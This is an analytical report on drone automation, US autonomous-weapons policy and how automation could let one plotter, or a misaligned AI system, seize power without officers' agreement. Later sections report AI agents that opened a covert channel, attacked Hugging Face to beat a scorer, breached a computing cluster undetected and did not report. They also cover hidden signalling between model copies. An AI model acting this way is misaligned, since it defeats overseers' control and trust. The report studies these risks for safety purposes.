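CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Most of these missions still need several people. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers it into the target using live video. Such a strike typically also involves someone who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

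Large drones need far more people. In 2011 the US Air Force put the number needed to keep one Predator in the air for 24 hours at 168. That is an old figure for an aircraft the Air Force has since retired, but it shows how much of the work takes place outside the cockpit. Tests of drone swarms give very different numbers:

| System | Status | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone in Ukraine | In use | 3 to 6 for one drone hitting a target |
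| Predator | In use in 2011 | 168 to keep one in the air for 24 hours |
| Global Hawk, a larger surveillance drone | In use in 2011 | 300 for one aircraft |
| Swarm of small air and ground robots, run by the US research agency DARPA | Field test in 2021 | 1 supervisor for more than 100 |
| Chinese drone swarm | Test reported by state television in January 2026 | 1 soldier for more than 200 |

The rows cover different groups of workers. The Air Force figures include mechanics and the analysts who study drone recordings, while the swarm figures include only the operator and leave out the people who charged the batteries and took the machines to the test site.

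Software has taken over parts of the drone pilot's job. Ukrainian drones routinely use automatic target recognition and navigation aids, which help most when jamming breaks the link to the pilot. It is less clear whether any drone in use can do the whole job. CSIS says that no one has fielded a drone that can plan its route, find a target and attack it entirely by itself, and that Russia's V2U has come closest. But later in the same paper, CSIS says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. A cautious reading is that Russia is trying such drones in combat, with uncertain results.

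Narrower kinds of lethal autonomy are decades old. Israel's Harpy, from the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it without further approval. Air defences can also fire automatically, because people may be too slow to stop an incoming missile. In 2003, during the Iraq war, US Patriot batteries in a largely automatic mode shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Operators were present but had learned to trust the system.

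Other weapons fly without a pilot but don't choose what to hit. Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. A basic Shahed flies to coordinates that someone entered before launch.

### Directing many machines at once

A mid-level commander decides which unit does what and keeps units out of one another's way. Ukraine now does much of the supporting work with software called Delta, which volunteers started in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensors and reports from civilians, and helps units share the airspace. Ukraine has around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, so doing this work by hand would be very difficult. Russia is building a similar system, Svod, and its drone units already use civilian-made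 software called Glaz/Groza.

Delta shows commanders what is happening and helps them coordinate, but people still order the attacks. CSIS expects this kind of software to eventually make decisions all the way from detecting a target to striking it.

The United States is behind Ukraine, at least in joining its systems together. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each have their own command software project, and drone manufacturers supply control software that works only with their own products. Maven was built to find targets and doesn't yet plan missions or manage thousands of drones in real time. In May 2026 the Army brought contractors to Fort Carson in Colorado for a sprint to make their systems work together. CSIS wants the military to own one system that can direct any approved drone.

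The US Air Force is developing drones, called loyal wingmen, to replace human wingmen. The first two prototypes flew in August and October 2025. China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and ground robots at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. A parade shows that a country has built the machines, but observers can learn little from it about how well units can use them or how many people the machines require.

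### What US policy requires of autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise that judgment by choosing where, when and against what kind of target to release an autonomous weapon, since the directive doesn't require a person to approve every attack.

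Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins: the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military fields such a weapon, three officials must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or mission requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

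Semi-autonomous weapons, for which a person selects the targets, don't need this review. Neither do supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles by firing at objects such as incoming missiles. The directive doesn't apply at all to cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles, such as a robot that only carries ammunition.

The directive also requires rigorous testing under realistic conditions, and makes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation largely responsible for the standards. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut that office's staff roughly in half. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list, according to Kane and Chaudhry.

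On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the January 2023 version still appears to be the latest public text.

The order started an argument about definitions. The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting and attacking targets, not by how sophisticated the technology is (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A fairly simple weapon like the Harpy therefore counts as autonomous, while an advanced AI system that picks a thousand targets does not, as long as a person approves each one.

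CSIS wants the definition to cover software that directs weapons as well as the weapons themselves, but its paper describes two different scopes. The proposed definition covers any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which would exclude Maven if officers approve every strike. CSIS then says the directive would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would probably include Maven. The second version would bring far more software under review, including the systems most likely to shape a commander's decisions.

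*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that updating the current definitions would be enough. *Trump’s AI mandate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, calls instead for building human control into the systems themselves. Congress may also set its own rules. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons last summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

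### Would the new US command control any forces?

Several new organisations are meant to speed up the US military's use of drones, but only some of them could order a drone to take off.

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon set up in 2025, finds and tests technology. Its budget for fiscal year 2026 was $225.9 million. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. The Pentagon's acting comptroller called the group a "pathfinder" and said many of its programmes would run through the existing services.

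Congress has to approve the money. Budget documents tie $39.2 billion of the drone request to mandatory funding, which is outside the annual spending bills. The money to start a new Autonomous Warfare Command also depended on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The bill's passage was in doubt in late October, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026).

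In a memo dated 29 June, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), Hegseth also put one official in charge of buying drones. The portfolio manager is responsible for small and medium aerial drones, most sea and ground robots, swarming software and defences against drones, but not the largest existing programmes. The manager can direct the services' spending, set common technical standards and stop the fielding of a system. Under the memo, the manager's power to take charge of other offices' staff "does not extend to the operational employment of military forces".

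The Autonomous Warfare Command might have more power. Hegseth announced it on 30 September with "service-like authorities" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The phrase usually refers to training and equipping forces, as the Army and Navy do. US Special Operations Command has similar powers and also commands forces, so one organisation can do both.

A planning team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Its memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained, sets these dates:

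| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on the command's powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate a commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Begin operating |

None of these steps transfers a drone unit to the command. Its approved mission is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap unmanned systems and to "deliver persistent combat power". The first phrase describes buying and supplying equipment, but the second could mean either commanding forces in battle or only providing them to other commanders. The Pentagon wants to create a unified combatant command, which would normally direct forces, but that requires legislation. The memo says that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

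Each service will set up a component of the new command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Army is also creating its own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, Scanlon (2026) reports in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*.

The clearest plan for a command that would use these machines comes from US Southern Command, the regional command for most of Latin America, which began setting up its own autonomous warfare command in April 2026. A spokesperson said the new command would "employ autonomous, semi-autonomous, and unmanned platforms". The statement describes a plan and doesn't specify how many machines the command will have.

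The US military also plans to put drones in ordinary units. In April 2025 the Department of Defense (2025) ordered the Army to field unmanned systems in every division by the end of 2026. Under that plan, division commanders would control many drones as well as the soldiers around them.

### Supply, production, guarding and repair

Ukraine uses ground robots to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, and lay and clear mines. This keeps soldiers off dangerous roads, but the robots usually need a remote operator, and people load and unload them.

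Uncrewed aircraft also save the labour of rescuing downed crews. When Iran shot down a US F-15E on 2 April 2026, rescuing its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, according to CSIS.

However, the Pentagon seems to expect its drones to need many people. Hegseth's June memo exempts jobs in drone programmes from hiring freezes and staff cuts, and the services are creating new careers in robotics. The memo also makes the portfolio manager responsible for working out how to resupply, maintain and recover drones in contested areas. This is a plan for future work, so it is little evidence of how much of that work machines can do now.

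Military production is only partly automated. Factories have long used robots to make circuit boards and other standard parts, but Ukrainian workshops assemble many FPV drones by hand. A coup plotter could use machines that already exist, so automated production matters mainly to someone who wants to build a new force in secret.

Guarding a base is partly automated. Cameras and radar can watch a fence all night, and some defences can shoot down incoming drones or missiles under an operator's supervision. Dealing with people on the ground is harder to automate. Israel had cameras, sensors and remotely operated machine guns along the Gaza border when Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023. Hamas used small drones to disable some of the guns and communications towers, and its fighters then broke through the fence and overran nearby bases.

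Repair and arming are probably the furthest from automation. Software can predict when a part will fail, but someone has to reach the part, work out what else is broken and replace it, often outdoors and in bad light. Arming involves explosives, which need careful handling. In a typical FPV strike in Ukraine, an engineer still has to prepare the payload before the drone takes off.

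## Which level of automation would remove the need for officers to agree?

The amount of automation a plotter needs depends on how long he wants to stay in power. The engineer who arms a drone has little influence over a coup that succeeds in a single flight, but a great deal if the plotter has to defend the capital for a month.

### Taking a capital and keeping it

Early on the morning of 13 March 1920, a brigade of 5,000 to 6,000 men marched into Berlin and took control of the city in an attempt to overthrow the German government. General Walther von Lüttwitz and Wolfgang Kapp, a civil servant, led the coup. During the night the defence minister had asked the senior commanders to defend the government buildings, but all except two had refused to fire on fellow soldiers.

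*Civil Resistance Against Coups* (Zunes, 2017) describes how the ministers, who had fled, called a general strike that up to 12 million workers joined. Berlin lost its gas, water and electricity. The banks refused to give the plotters money, and the plotters couldn't even find secretaries to type their memos. Most of the army had supported the coup or stayed neutral, which was enough for the plotters to take Berlin but not to govern Germany, and the coup collapsed after four days.

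Zunes concludes that controlling government buildings is different from controlling the state. A coup leader who holds the buildings still needs civilian and security staff, local governments, independent institutions and the public to recognise his authority. But Zunes's examples can't show how often non-cooperation works, because he chose them to illustrate different kinds of resistance. They include Honduras in 2009 and the Maldives in 2012, where large campaigns against a coup failed.

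Civilians don't always resist coups. The Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn't a Bug* describes civilian support as a common part of coups, citing M62, a coalition of civil society groups in Niger. A plotter with a popular cause might easily find civilians willing to do office work.

It also matters whether the people helping a plotter know about the coup. A mechanic who fuels drones for what he believes is an exercise hasn't agreed to a coup. A plotter might keep up that story for a day but is unlikely to keep it up for a month.

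### Six levels of automation

Armies have no agreed scale for this purpose. The one below is original to this report, and its entries are judgements, not findings from any study. It assumes that the force in question makes up a decisive share of the armed forces, that the plotter controls any software that runs it, and that no other force intervenes. Each row lists the people whose agreement he needs, and each column adds to the one before it.

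| Level of automation | To seize the capital in a day | Also, to hold it for a month | Also, to rule for years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI advice to human-led units | Commanders and their soldiers | Supply and repair staff, senior officials | Arms makers, civil servants, much of the workforce |
| 2. Remotely operated weapons | Commanders and weapon operators | Supply and repair staff, base guards, senior officials | Arms makers, civil servants, much of the workforce |
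| 3. Weapons that engage on their own after human tasking | The commanders who task them | Supply and repair staff, base guards, senior officials | Arms makers, civil servants, much of the workforce |
| 4. Software that commands groups of machines | Nobody else | Supply and repair staff and their officers, base guards, senior officials | Arms makers, civil servants, much of the workforce |
| 5. Automated supply, repair and base security | Nobody else | Power and fuel workers, senior officials | Arms makers, civil servants, much of the workforce |
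| 6. Automated production as well | Nobody else | Power and fuel workers, senior officials | Civil servants, much of the workforce |

Officers' agreement stops being necessary at level 4 for a short seizure and at level 5 for lasting rule.

An army can be at several levels at once. Kane and Chaudhry describe US Central Command using Claude to suggest targets in Iran, which is level 1, and most Ukrainian strike drones are at level 2. Neither level removes the coordination problem. At level 2, the people who might refuse to shoot are pilots at screens instead of soldiers in the street, but each pilot still has a commander, and each commander still has to guess what the other commanders will do.

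At level 3 there are no pilots who could refuse at the last moment, but people still decide where each group of weapons goes and when it stops. If ten commanders make these decisions, the plotter needs most of them. One commander acting alone could perhaps assassinate the whole cabinet with a programmed strike, but the other commanders would then have to decide whom to obey, which is the same coordination problem.

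Level 4 is different because software does the middle commander's work. The plotter gives it an objective, such as taking the ministries and closing the bridges, and the software divides the job among the machines and adjusts when something goes wrong. If the machines are armed, fuelled and able to leave their bases by themselves, he can take the capital without any officer's cooperation.

At level 4, he will need people again within days or weeks. The machines run down and have to be reloaded, and the mechanics who could reload them serve in units with their own officers. If those officers send their staff home, the force shrinks. The coordination problem therefore returns, but for supply and maintenance officers instead of battalion commanders.

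Level 5 adds operational autonomy, so the plotter has no military staff to persuade, and his own side is less able to remove him once he holds power. Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba took power in Burkina Faso in January 2022, and other officers removed him eight months later. A ruler at level 4 could lose power in the same way, but at level 5 he could dismiss every officer he distrusted and the machines would keep running.

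Automated forces would still depend on the civilian economy. The 1920 strike against the Kapp Putsch cut off Berlin's electricity. A similar outage would be a serious problem for battery-powered robots unless their bases had generators and plenty of fuel.

Automated production adds little in the first month, because armies keep spare machines and parts in stock. Over several years the stock runs out, and a ruler without automated production then depends on the people who make replacements.

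### Could armed machines force the mechanics to work?

People were arguing about the difference between levels 4 and 5 long before either was close. In 2013 the novelist Daniel Suarez gave a TED talk warning that lethal autonomy would let a few people gather a great deal of power. *Near-Term Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the talk, added that drones can't revolt as soldiers can. It pointed out that even Hitler had to convince people, while a tyrant with an army of drones wouldn't have to fear a mutiny.

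A reader replied that the number of people involved might fall, but not to a handful, because machines still need logistics, maintenance and programming. The author estimated that a robot army might take as many programmers as Microsoft had employees (97,811) and as many engineers and factory workers as Boeing had (171,700). Doubling that total to allow for maintenance and supply gives about 540,000 people, or less than half a percent of the 120 million Americans fit for military service. Another reader objected that the right comparison was with the actual armed forces. The Pentagon has 3 million people working for it today, and 540,000 is 18% of that.

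Neither percentage is very informative about a coup, because most of those people would have finished their work years earlier, for a lawful government. The author asked a more relevant question, which was how many of them would have to know what the plotter was really planning. A one-day seizure at level 4 could succeed without any of them knowing.

The author then suggested that once the robots existed, a tyrant could use them to force maintenance and logistics staff to keep working. The reader who had raised the size of the armed forces answered that this confused lethal autonomy with operational autonomy, because people still have to load, fuel and launch a robot that chooses its own targets. A tyrant can't threaten the mechanics on a base with drones that those same mechanics would have to launch. He could threaten them with drones from another base, but that would start a civil war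 inside his own forces, and the reader saw no reason why it would go better for him with drones than with rifles.

Level 4 might remove the need for officers to agree if obedient machines guarded the mechanics. A tyrant who posts riflemen to watch the mechanics has to worry about the riflemen, and then about whoever watches them. Obedient machines would not need watchers, but at level 4 they still depend on the mechanics they are guarding.

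One proposal is that a tyrant could start small. A few willing people would operate a few drones, use them to coerce a larger group into operating more, and so on. Whether this works depends on how many machines one worker can keep running and how many workers one machine can guard. The force grows if the product of these two numbers is greater than one.

Suppose each machine needs three workers to keep it running and can guard two. Then 30 willing workers keep ten machines running, which guard 20 more workers, who can keep only six machines running. Each round is smaller than the last, until no machines are running. But if one worker can keep four machines running and each machine can guard five workers, a single willing worker keeps four machines running, which guard 20 coerced workers, who keep 80 machines running.

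The Predator was far from that point. It needed 168 people for 24 hours in the air, and a single aircraft can't guard that many people in hangars and offices. It did save labour compared with an F-16 fighter, though readers disputed this because an F-16 needed fewer than 100 people per mission. An F-16 stays up for only three or four hours, so it needed up to about 30 people per hour in the air, while the Predator needed seven. That saving was still far too small for a few drones to hold their own ground crews captive.

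The objection therefore seems right for levels 2 and 3, and for a plotter at level 4 trying to hold on for a month. The coercion argument fits a force partway to level 5, with robots that can charge themselves and guard a building but can't repair one another or handle ammunition. They could force a small group of mechanics to work for weeks, but the mechanics might do the work badly on purpose, and the plotter would need someone he trusted, or very good software, to notice sabotage such as a loose connector. The coercion argument no longer applies at full level 5, because the force has no human workers to coerce.

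The dispute hardly matters for a one-day seizure. Suppose a plotter patrols a capital with 300 drones. Each flies for 40 minutes and then spends 80 minutes on an automatic charging pad, so it makes 12 flights a day, and about 100 drones are in the air at any time. One flight in 500 ends with a fault that only a person can fix. If all the mechanics walk out, the fleet loses 2.4% of its drones a day. The plotter has 293 drones after one day, about 145 after a month and about 34 after three months.

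The contrast is sharper with less reliable drones. If one flight in 50 ends in a fault, 228 drones are left after a day, but only about six after two weeks. The fault rates are invented, but at either rate the mechanics can do little to stop a quick seizure of power, though they can greatly shorten the period of control that follows.

### How few people control a decisive share?

Whether officers still need to agree depends on the army's level of automation and on how few nodes control a decisive share of its forces, which is Torges's measure. Two armies with identical machines can divide control of them very differently.

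To turn this into a number, list every group of people who could together move a decisive share, by any route, and count the members of the smallest group. The plotter counts as one of them. Here is the result for an army of ten equal automated units, any six of which are decisive:

| Who controls the ten units | Fewest people who can move six |
|---|---|
| One account commands all ten | 1 |
| Ten people command one unit each | 6 |
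| One account commands all ten, but two people must approve each order | 2 |
| Any of these, and one person also controls a shared update channel | 1 |

The machines could be at level 4 in every row. The level determines which people can still obstruct the plotter, and how many of them he has to win over depends on how control is divided.

Control over software updates is easy to overlook. A country might appoint ten commanders from rival services, give each a separate key, and believe that a coup needs six of them. But if one engineer can install new software on all ten units, that engineer can make six of them accept orders from a new key without any commander's agreement. A country that divides command therefore also has to divide every other means of controlling the machines, for example by requiring a second person to approve each update.

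Requiring more people to agree to a coup helps protect a government, partly because recruiting them is dangerous. Suppose each person the plotter approaches has a 10% chance of reporting him. If he is one of the ten commanders and needs five others, the chance that none of them reports him is 59%. If he needs only one other person's approval, the chance is 90%. If he controls the only account that can command the forces, he can act without recruiting anyone who might report him.

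The count does not measure whether the people are independent. An account that needs approval from both a general and the general's aide scores 2, the same as one that needs approval from a general and a judge. But the general can order the aide to approve, so the first arrangement is closer to 1.

It also leaves out who could stop a coup that has already begun. If any five of ten separate commanders refuse, the plotter is one unit short. No commander can refuse when there is a single account, though a mechanic or a network operator might be able to.

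### How much force is a decisive share?

Six of the ten units are decisive in this example because they outnumber the other four. Suppose the plotter always wins if his units outnumber those fighting against him. This is a simplification, since a defended city can hold out against a larger force. If human-led troops worth *h* units fight for the government, a plotter with *k* automated units faces 10 − *k* + *h* opposing units, so he wins if *k* is greater than (10 + *h*)/2.

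If *h* is 4, the plotter needs eight automated units instead of six. The minimum number of people needed for a coup then rises from six to eight if each of the ten units has its own commander, but stays at one if a single account controls them all. If *h* is 10 or more, even all ten units are not enough. The plotter then needs some of the human-led troops to change sides or stand aside, so officers again face the coordination problem, however advanced the machines are.

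The behavior of the other machines matters just as much. Davidson suggested on AXRP that a plotter might need only 10% of the systems to be secretly loyal to him if the other 90% are built to do nothing in a chaotic constitutional crisis. In the example, one unit would then face no opposition, so any one of the ten commanders could carry out the coup alone. A seemingly prudent rule that machines stay in their hangars when it isn't clear who is in charge would therefore keep them from stopping a small part of the force that doesn't follow it.

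Distance matters because only troops who can arrive in time count towards *h*. On 16 September 2015 the presidential guard of Burkina Faso, a unit of about 1,300 men based in the capital, detained the president and the prime minister. On the first day nobody nearby was strong enough to free them. Army units then marched in from the provinces while civilians protested, and by 23 September the coup had failed. The guard was a decisive share only until those units arrived. An automated force of the same strength could presumably have held the same buildings on the first day, but it would have faced the same army later.

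Foreign troops can also affect whether a coup succeeds. When soldiers in Benin announced on television on 7 December 2025 that they had overthrown President Patrice Talon, the government asked for military assistance. Nigeria intervened to support it, and the attempt failed that day. A plotter who had taken control of every machine in Benin's army would still have faced the Nigerian air force.

A country that automates can therefore keep some of the protection that came from needing officers to agree, by keeping enough of its force in human units. How much is enough depends on where those units are stationed. A strong infantry division two days from the capital does little to prevent a quick seizure of power, but it could make keeping power very difficult. A weaker brigade in the suburbs might prevent the seizure, if its officers are willing to fight.

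### Civilians, officials and lasting rule

Level 6 automates arms factories but not tax offices, hospitals or ports. A ruler at that level would not need people for the army but would still need most of the population to keep the country running.

Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because so much of society was dissatisfied with how it ran the country. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI might change this, because a ruler could use it to replace the people who stopped cooperating. Forethought likewise expects replacing workers with AI could make strikes ineffective. In Berlin in 1920, software could have replaced the secretaries, but restoring the water and electricity would have taken robots, or technicians willing to break the strike.

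Civilian and military automation could arrive in either order. A country might automate much of its office work while people still repaired all its drones, so its ruler could govern without clerks but would still need mechanics. Another country might build a self-maintaining army and still depend on ordinary workers for food and fuel.

Rulers also differ in how much cooperation they need. One who wants a prosperous economy needs millions of people to turn up and do their jobs reasonably well, while one who only wants to stay in power and export oil needs far fewer. Fear also produces some cooperation, since a worker who thinks resistance is hopeless may go to work without supporting the regime. Officers' agreement stops being necessary at level 5, but it is much harder to say when everyone else's does.

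Cost is probably a smaller obstacle than it once looked. A ruler would need far fewer than one robot per citizen. A LessWrong reader calculated that maintaining 100 million robots, at only $6,000 a year each, would use up the entire US military budget. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to own and run, and might cost less than $1 after mass production. Even at $18, 100,000 robots working around the clock would cost about $16 billion a year, which a rich state could afford. The larger obstacle is that today's robots can't yet do most of the work.

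### How confident can one be?

A short seizure probably needs less automation than lasting rule, because staying in power adds work and automation does not make the early work harder than the later work. The 1920 coup followed the same pattern without automation, failing over the work that came after the seizure.

Level 4 is a less certain answer for a short seizure, because it assumes that machines can do what soldiers do in a coup, such as search buildings, tell a minister from a secretary, and hold a prisoner without killing him. Nobody has shown that a large group of machines can do this in a city without people directing them. If they can't, the plotter would need perhaps a few dozen human accomplices. He could probably recruit them in secret, so he still wouldn't need the officer corps to agree.

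The claim that lasting rule without officers' agreement would require Level 5 automation is closer to a guess because, as Roff noted, nobody has yet seen a system of repression without human enforcers.

The dates are even harder to predict. One LessWrong reader expected the US Air Force to be able to run a squadron, including its maintenance and command, without people in about 2065, but never a larger formation. Software has since taken over much of the planning, but repair and arming still depend on people. If progress stays this uneven, level 4 could arrive years before level 5.

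During those years a plotter could take a capital alone but would need help to keep it. He might still try, because he would no longer have to win over the officers first. He could seize the ministries with machines and then show on live television that he held them. An officer who gave the coup a 30% chance of success at dawn might give it 70% by noon, well above the 57% at which joining becomes the better choice in the earlier example. The plotter would still need supply officers and mechanics by the end of the week, but by then each of them would expect the others to go along.

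## Could misaligned AI systems use an automated force, and would they need to coordinate?

A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could seize a capital with machines if it had the same control over them as a human plotter. Torges counts this as a third threat, besides outside attackers and disloyal insiders. The autonomous systems in a chain of command might make catastrophic mistakes, or use their position to disempower the human government.

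Software that commands groups of machines already signs their tasks, so unlike a human plotter, it wouldn't need to obtain credentials or win over the people who hold them. It also wouldn't need to recruit officers or convince them that it would win.

A misaligned AI system would be in a weaker position than a human plotter if human-led units could still intervene. Few officers would want to serve a machine that had overthrown their government. Like the officer in the earlier example, most would probably never join, whatever the odds. The system would have to defeat these units or conceal its role by acting through a person. For example, an officer who receives a properly signed order from his general to stay in barracks may not know that a coup is under way.

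### Why obedience is not enough

In Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, Torges argues that aligning military AI with its commander's wishes "is not sufficient" as a safeguard, because a perfectly aligned AI could loyally serve someone staging a coup. During a constitutional crisis in 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders that AI systems trained only to obey would have carried out.

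The two dangers therefore need partly different remedies. Training a model to obey more reliably makes misalignment less likely but makes a disloyal commander more dangerous. Training it to refuse illegal orders restrains the commander but relies more on the model's own judgement, which is a drawback if nobody is sure what its goals are. Requiring a second person to approve each order would stop a lone general, but not a system that can send tasks without an order.

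### When would AI systems face the officers' problem?

If one model directs all ten units of the army in the earlier examples, it doesn't need anyone's agreement. Suppose instead that ten AI systems each control one unit, and six units are enough to seize power. Each system's best choice then depends on what the other nine will do, because a system that acts alone reveals itself, and people can then shut it down or retrain it.

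Game theorists call a simple version of this a stag hunt. Joining a seizure of power is like hunting the stag, and carrying on with normal work is like hunting a hare. In the version that *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) used to test AI models, two players who both hunt the stag get 4 each, and two who both hunt hares get 2 each. If only one hunts the stag, that player gets nothing and the other gets 3. If the other player hunts the stag with probability *q*, hunting the stag yields an average of 4*q* and hunting a hare yields 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2, so the stag is the better choice only if *q* is above two-thirds.

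Two copies of one model differ from two officers because what one copy does is evidence of what the other will do. Suppose that with probability *c* the second copy does whatever the first does, and that otherwise it picks at random. Hunting the stag then has an expected value of 2 + 2*c*, and hunting the hare 2.5 − 0.5*c*. The stag is better once *c* passes 20%, so even a modest tendency to act alike could be enough for the copies to coordinate.

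Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence in this way. AI models sometimes reason similarly. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to choose the same one of two options as another hospital's chief information officer, without communicating. It chose the option that came first alphabetically, reasoning that the other official faced the same logic and was probably thinking the same way. That task was harmless, and agreeing on a label is much easier than agreeing to overthrow a government.

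### Copies under one operator

In early July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some discovered they could leave messages for one another in the cache of a shared software repository. One agent, whose task was impossible, posted a request for help there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

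METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated what happened next. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents apparently wanted to pass the test. They had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, METR's AI classifier found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 21 in helping other agents. OpenAI had not actually set up a transcript check, so the agents could have just submitted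 their flags.

The way the agents joined the attack resembles a successful coup. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when one of them confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. Participation then rose quickly, and over 90% of the 533 established members joined. Every agent on the board could see that the attack was working and that others were joining. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

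The 90% figure overstates how readily AI agents in general would join. It covers only agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and many of those were already sharing ways to cheat. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board.

METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried. If 700 people had joined a plot and each had only a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody did would be less than 0.1%. Some agents noted that they had no obvious way to report, so a simple reporting channel might have led some to do so.

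About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They still had trouble coordinating. They duplicated work and overwrote one another's files. One accidentally impersonated another, and some then began signing their messages cryptographically. They had rules for pausing or vetoing a plan, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead.

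The agents did not all make the same choices. One decided that the attack was malicious and did not take part. Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that proposed it complied. Copies of a model can behave differently when they have received different inputs.

The incident shows that agents from one developer can find a way to communicate and settle on a large project that nobody assigned to them. It is weak evidence about a seizure of power, because the agents were trying to pass a test, they controlled no weapons, and METR didn't investigate whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, so METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled it.

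In one respect, coordination might be easier for AI systems in a military force. The systems that run a drone fleet would need a communication channel to do their job, so they would not have to improvise one, as the OpenAI agents did.

### Copies deployed separately

Suppose the army and the navy use the same model on networks that don't connect. The two copies share whatever dispositions they learned in training, but they receive different instructions and data. Without a way to communicate, they would have to coordinate tacitly, with each predicting which plan the other would pick as the obvious one.

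Two players who must name the same number between 1 and 100 will match 1% of the time if they choose at random. People do much better by picking numbers that stand out, such as 1 or 50. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on similar games and found that they often coordinated as well as people, or better. Models from the same family did better still. But more reasoning didn't help, and one model, after deliberating at length, often picked the first option on a randomly ordered list. Two copies doing this would fail to match if they saw the list in different orders.

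Separate copies might also hide signals in ordinary text, since military systems read one another's reports. Shirnin and Kudelya (2026), in *For Your Eyes Only*, had a model describe two words so that an isolated copy could tell which one was the target. Most of the models they tested did well when they could signal openly and much worse when they had to conceal the signal. One remained nearly perfect, so this kind of coordination is possible. However, the copies knew that they were playing a cooperative game, while a copy in a navy command centre would have to work out for itself that another copy was trying to cooperate.

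Agents can build on one another's work even if they never communicate directly. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face left keys in a shared cache. Agents in a separate test, which had no part in the attack, found the keys and used them to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. OpenAI noticed this on 19 July, and only then discovered the earlier attack. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that the first group passed its work on to two later generations of agents, which operated undetected for weeks.

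Separately deployed copies would have reasons to doubt each other that the agents on the board mostly lacked. One copy couldn't be sure that the other was still running the same weights, or that a message apparently from it wasn't a test by the people overseeing them both. An officer whom a colleague invites to join a plot also has to worry that the invitation is a test.

### Models from different developers

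Coordination should be hardest when the systems come from different companies. Shirnin and Kudelya found that signalling worked less well between model families than within them. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* found differences in cooperation between providers and between generations of models. Updating one armed service's model might therefore prevent an understanding that the older version could have reached.

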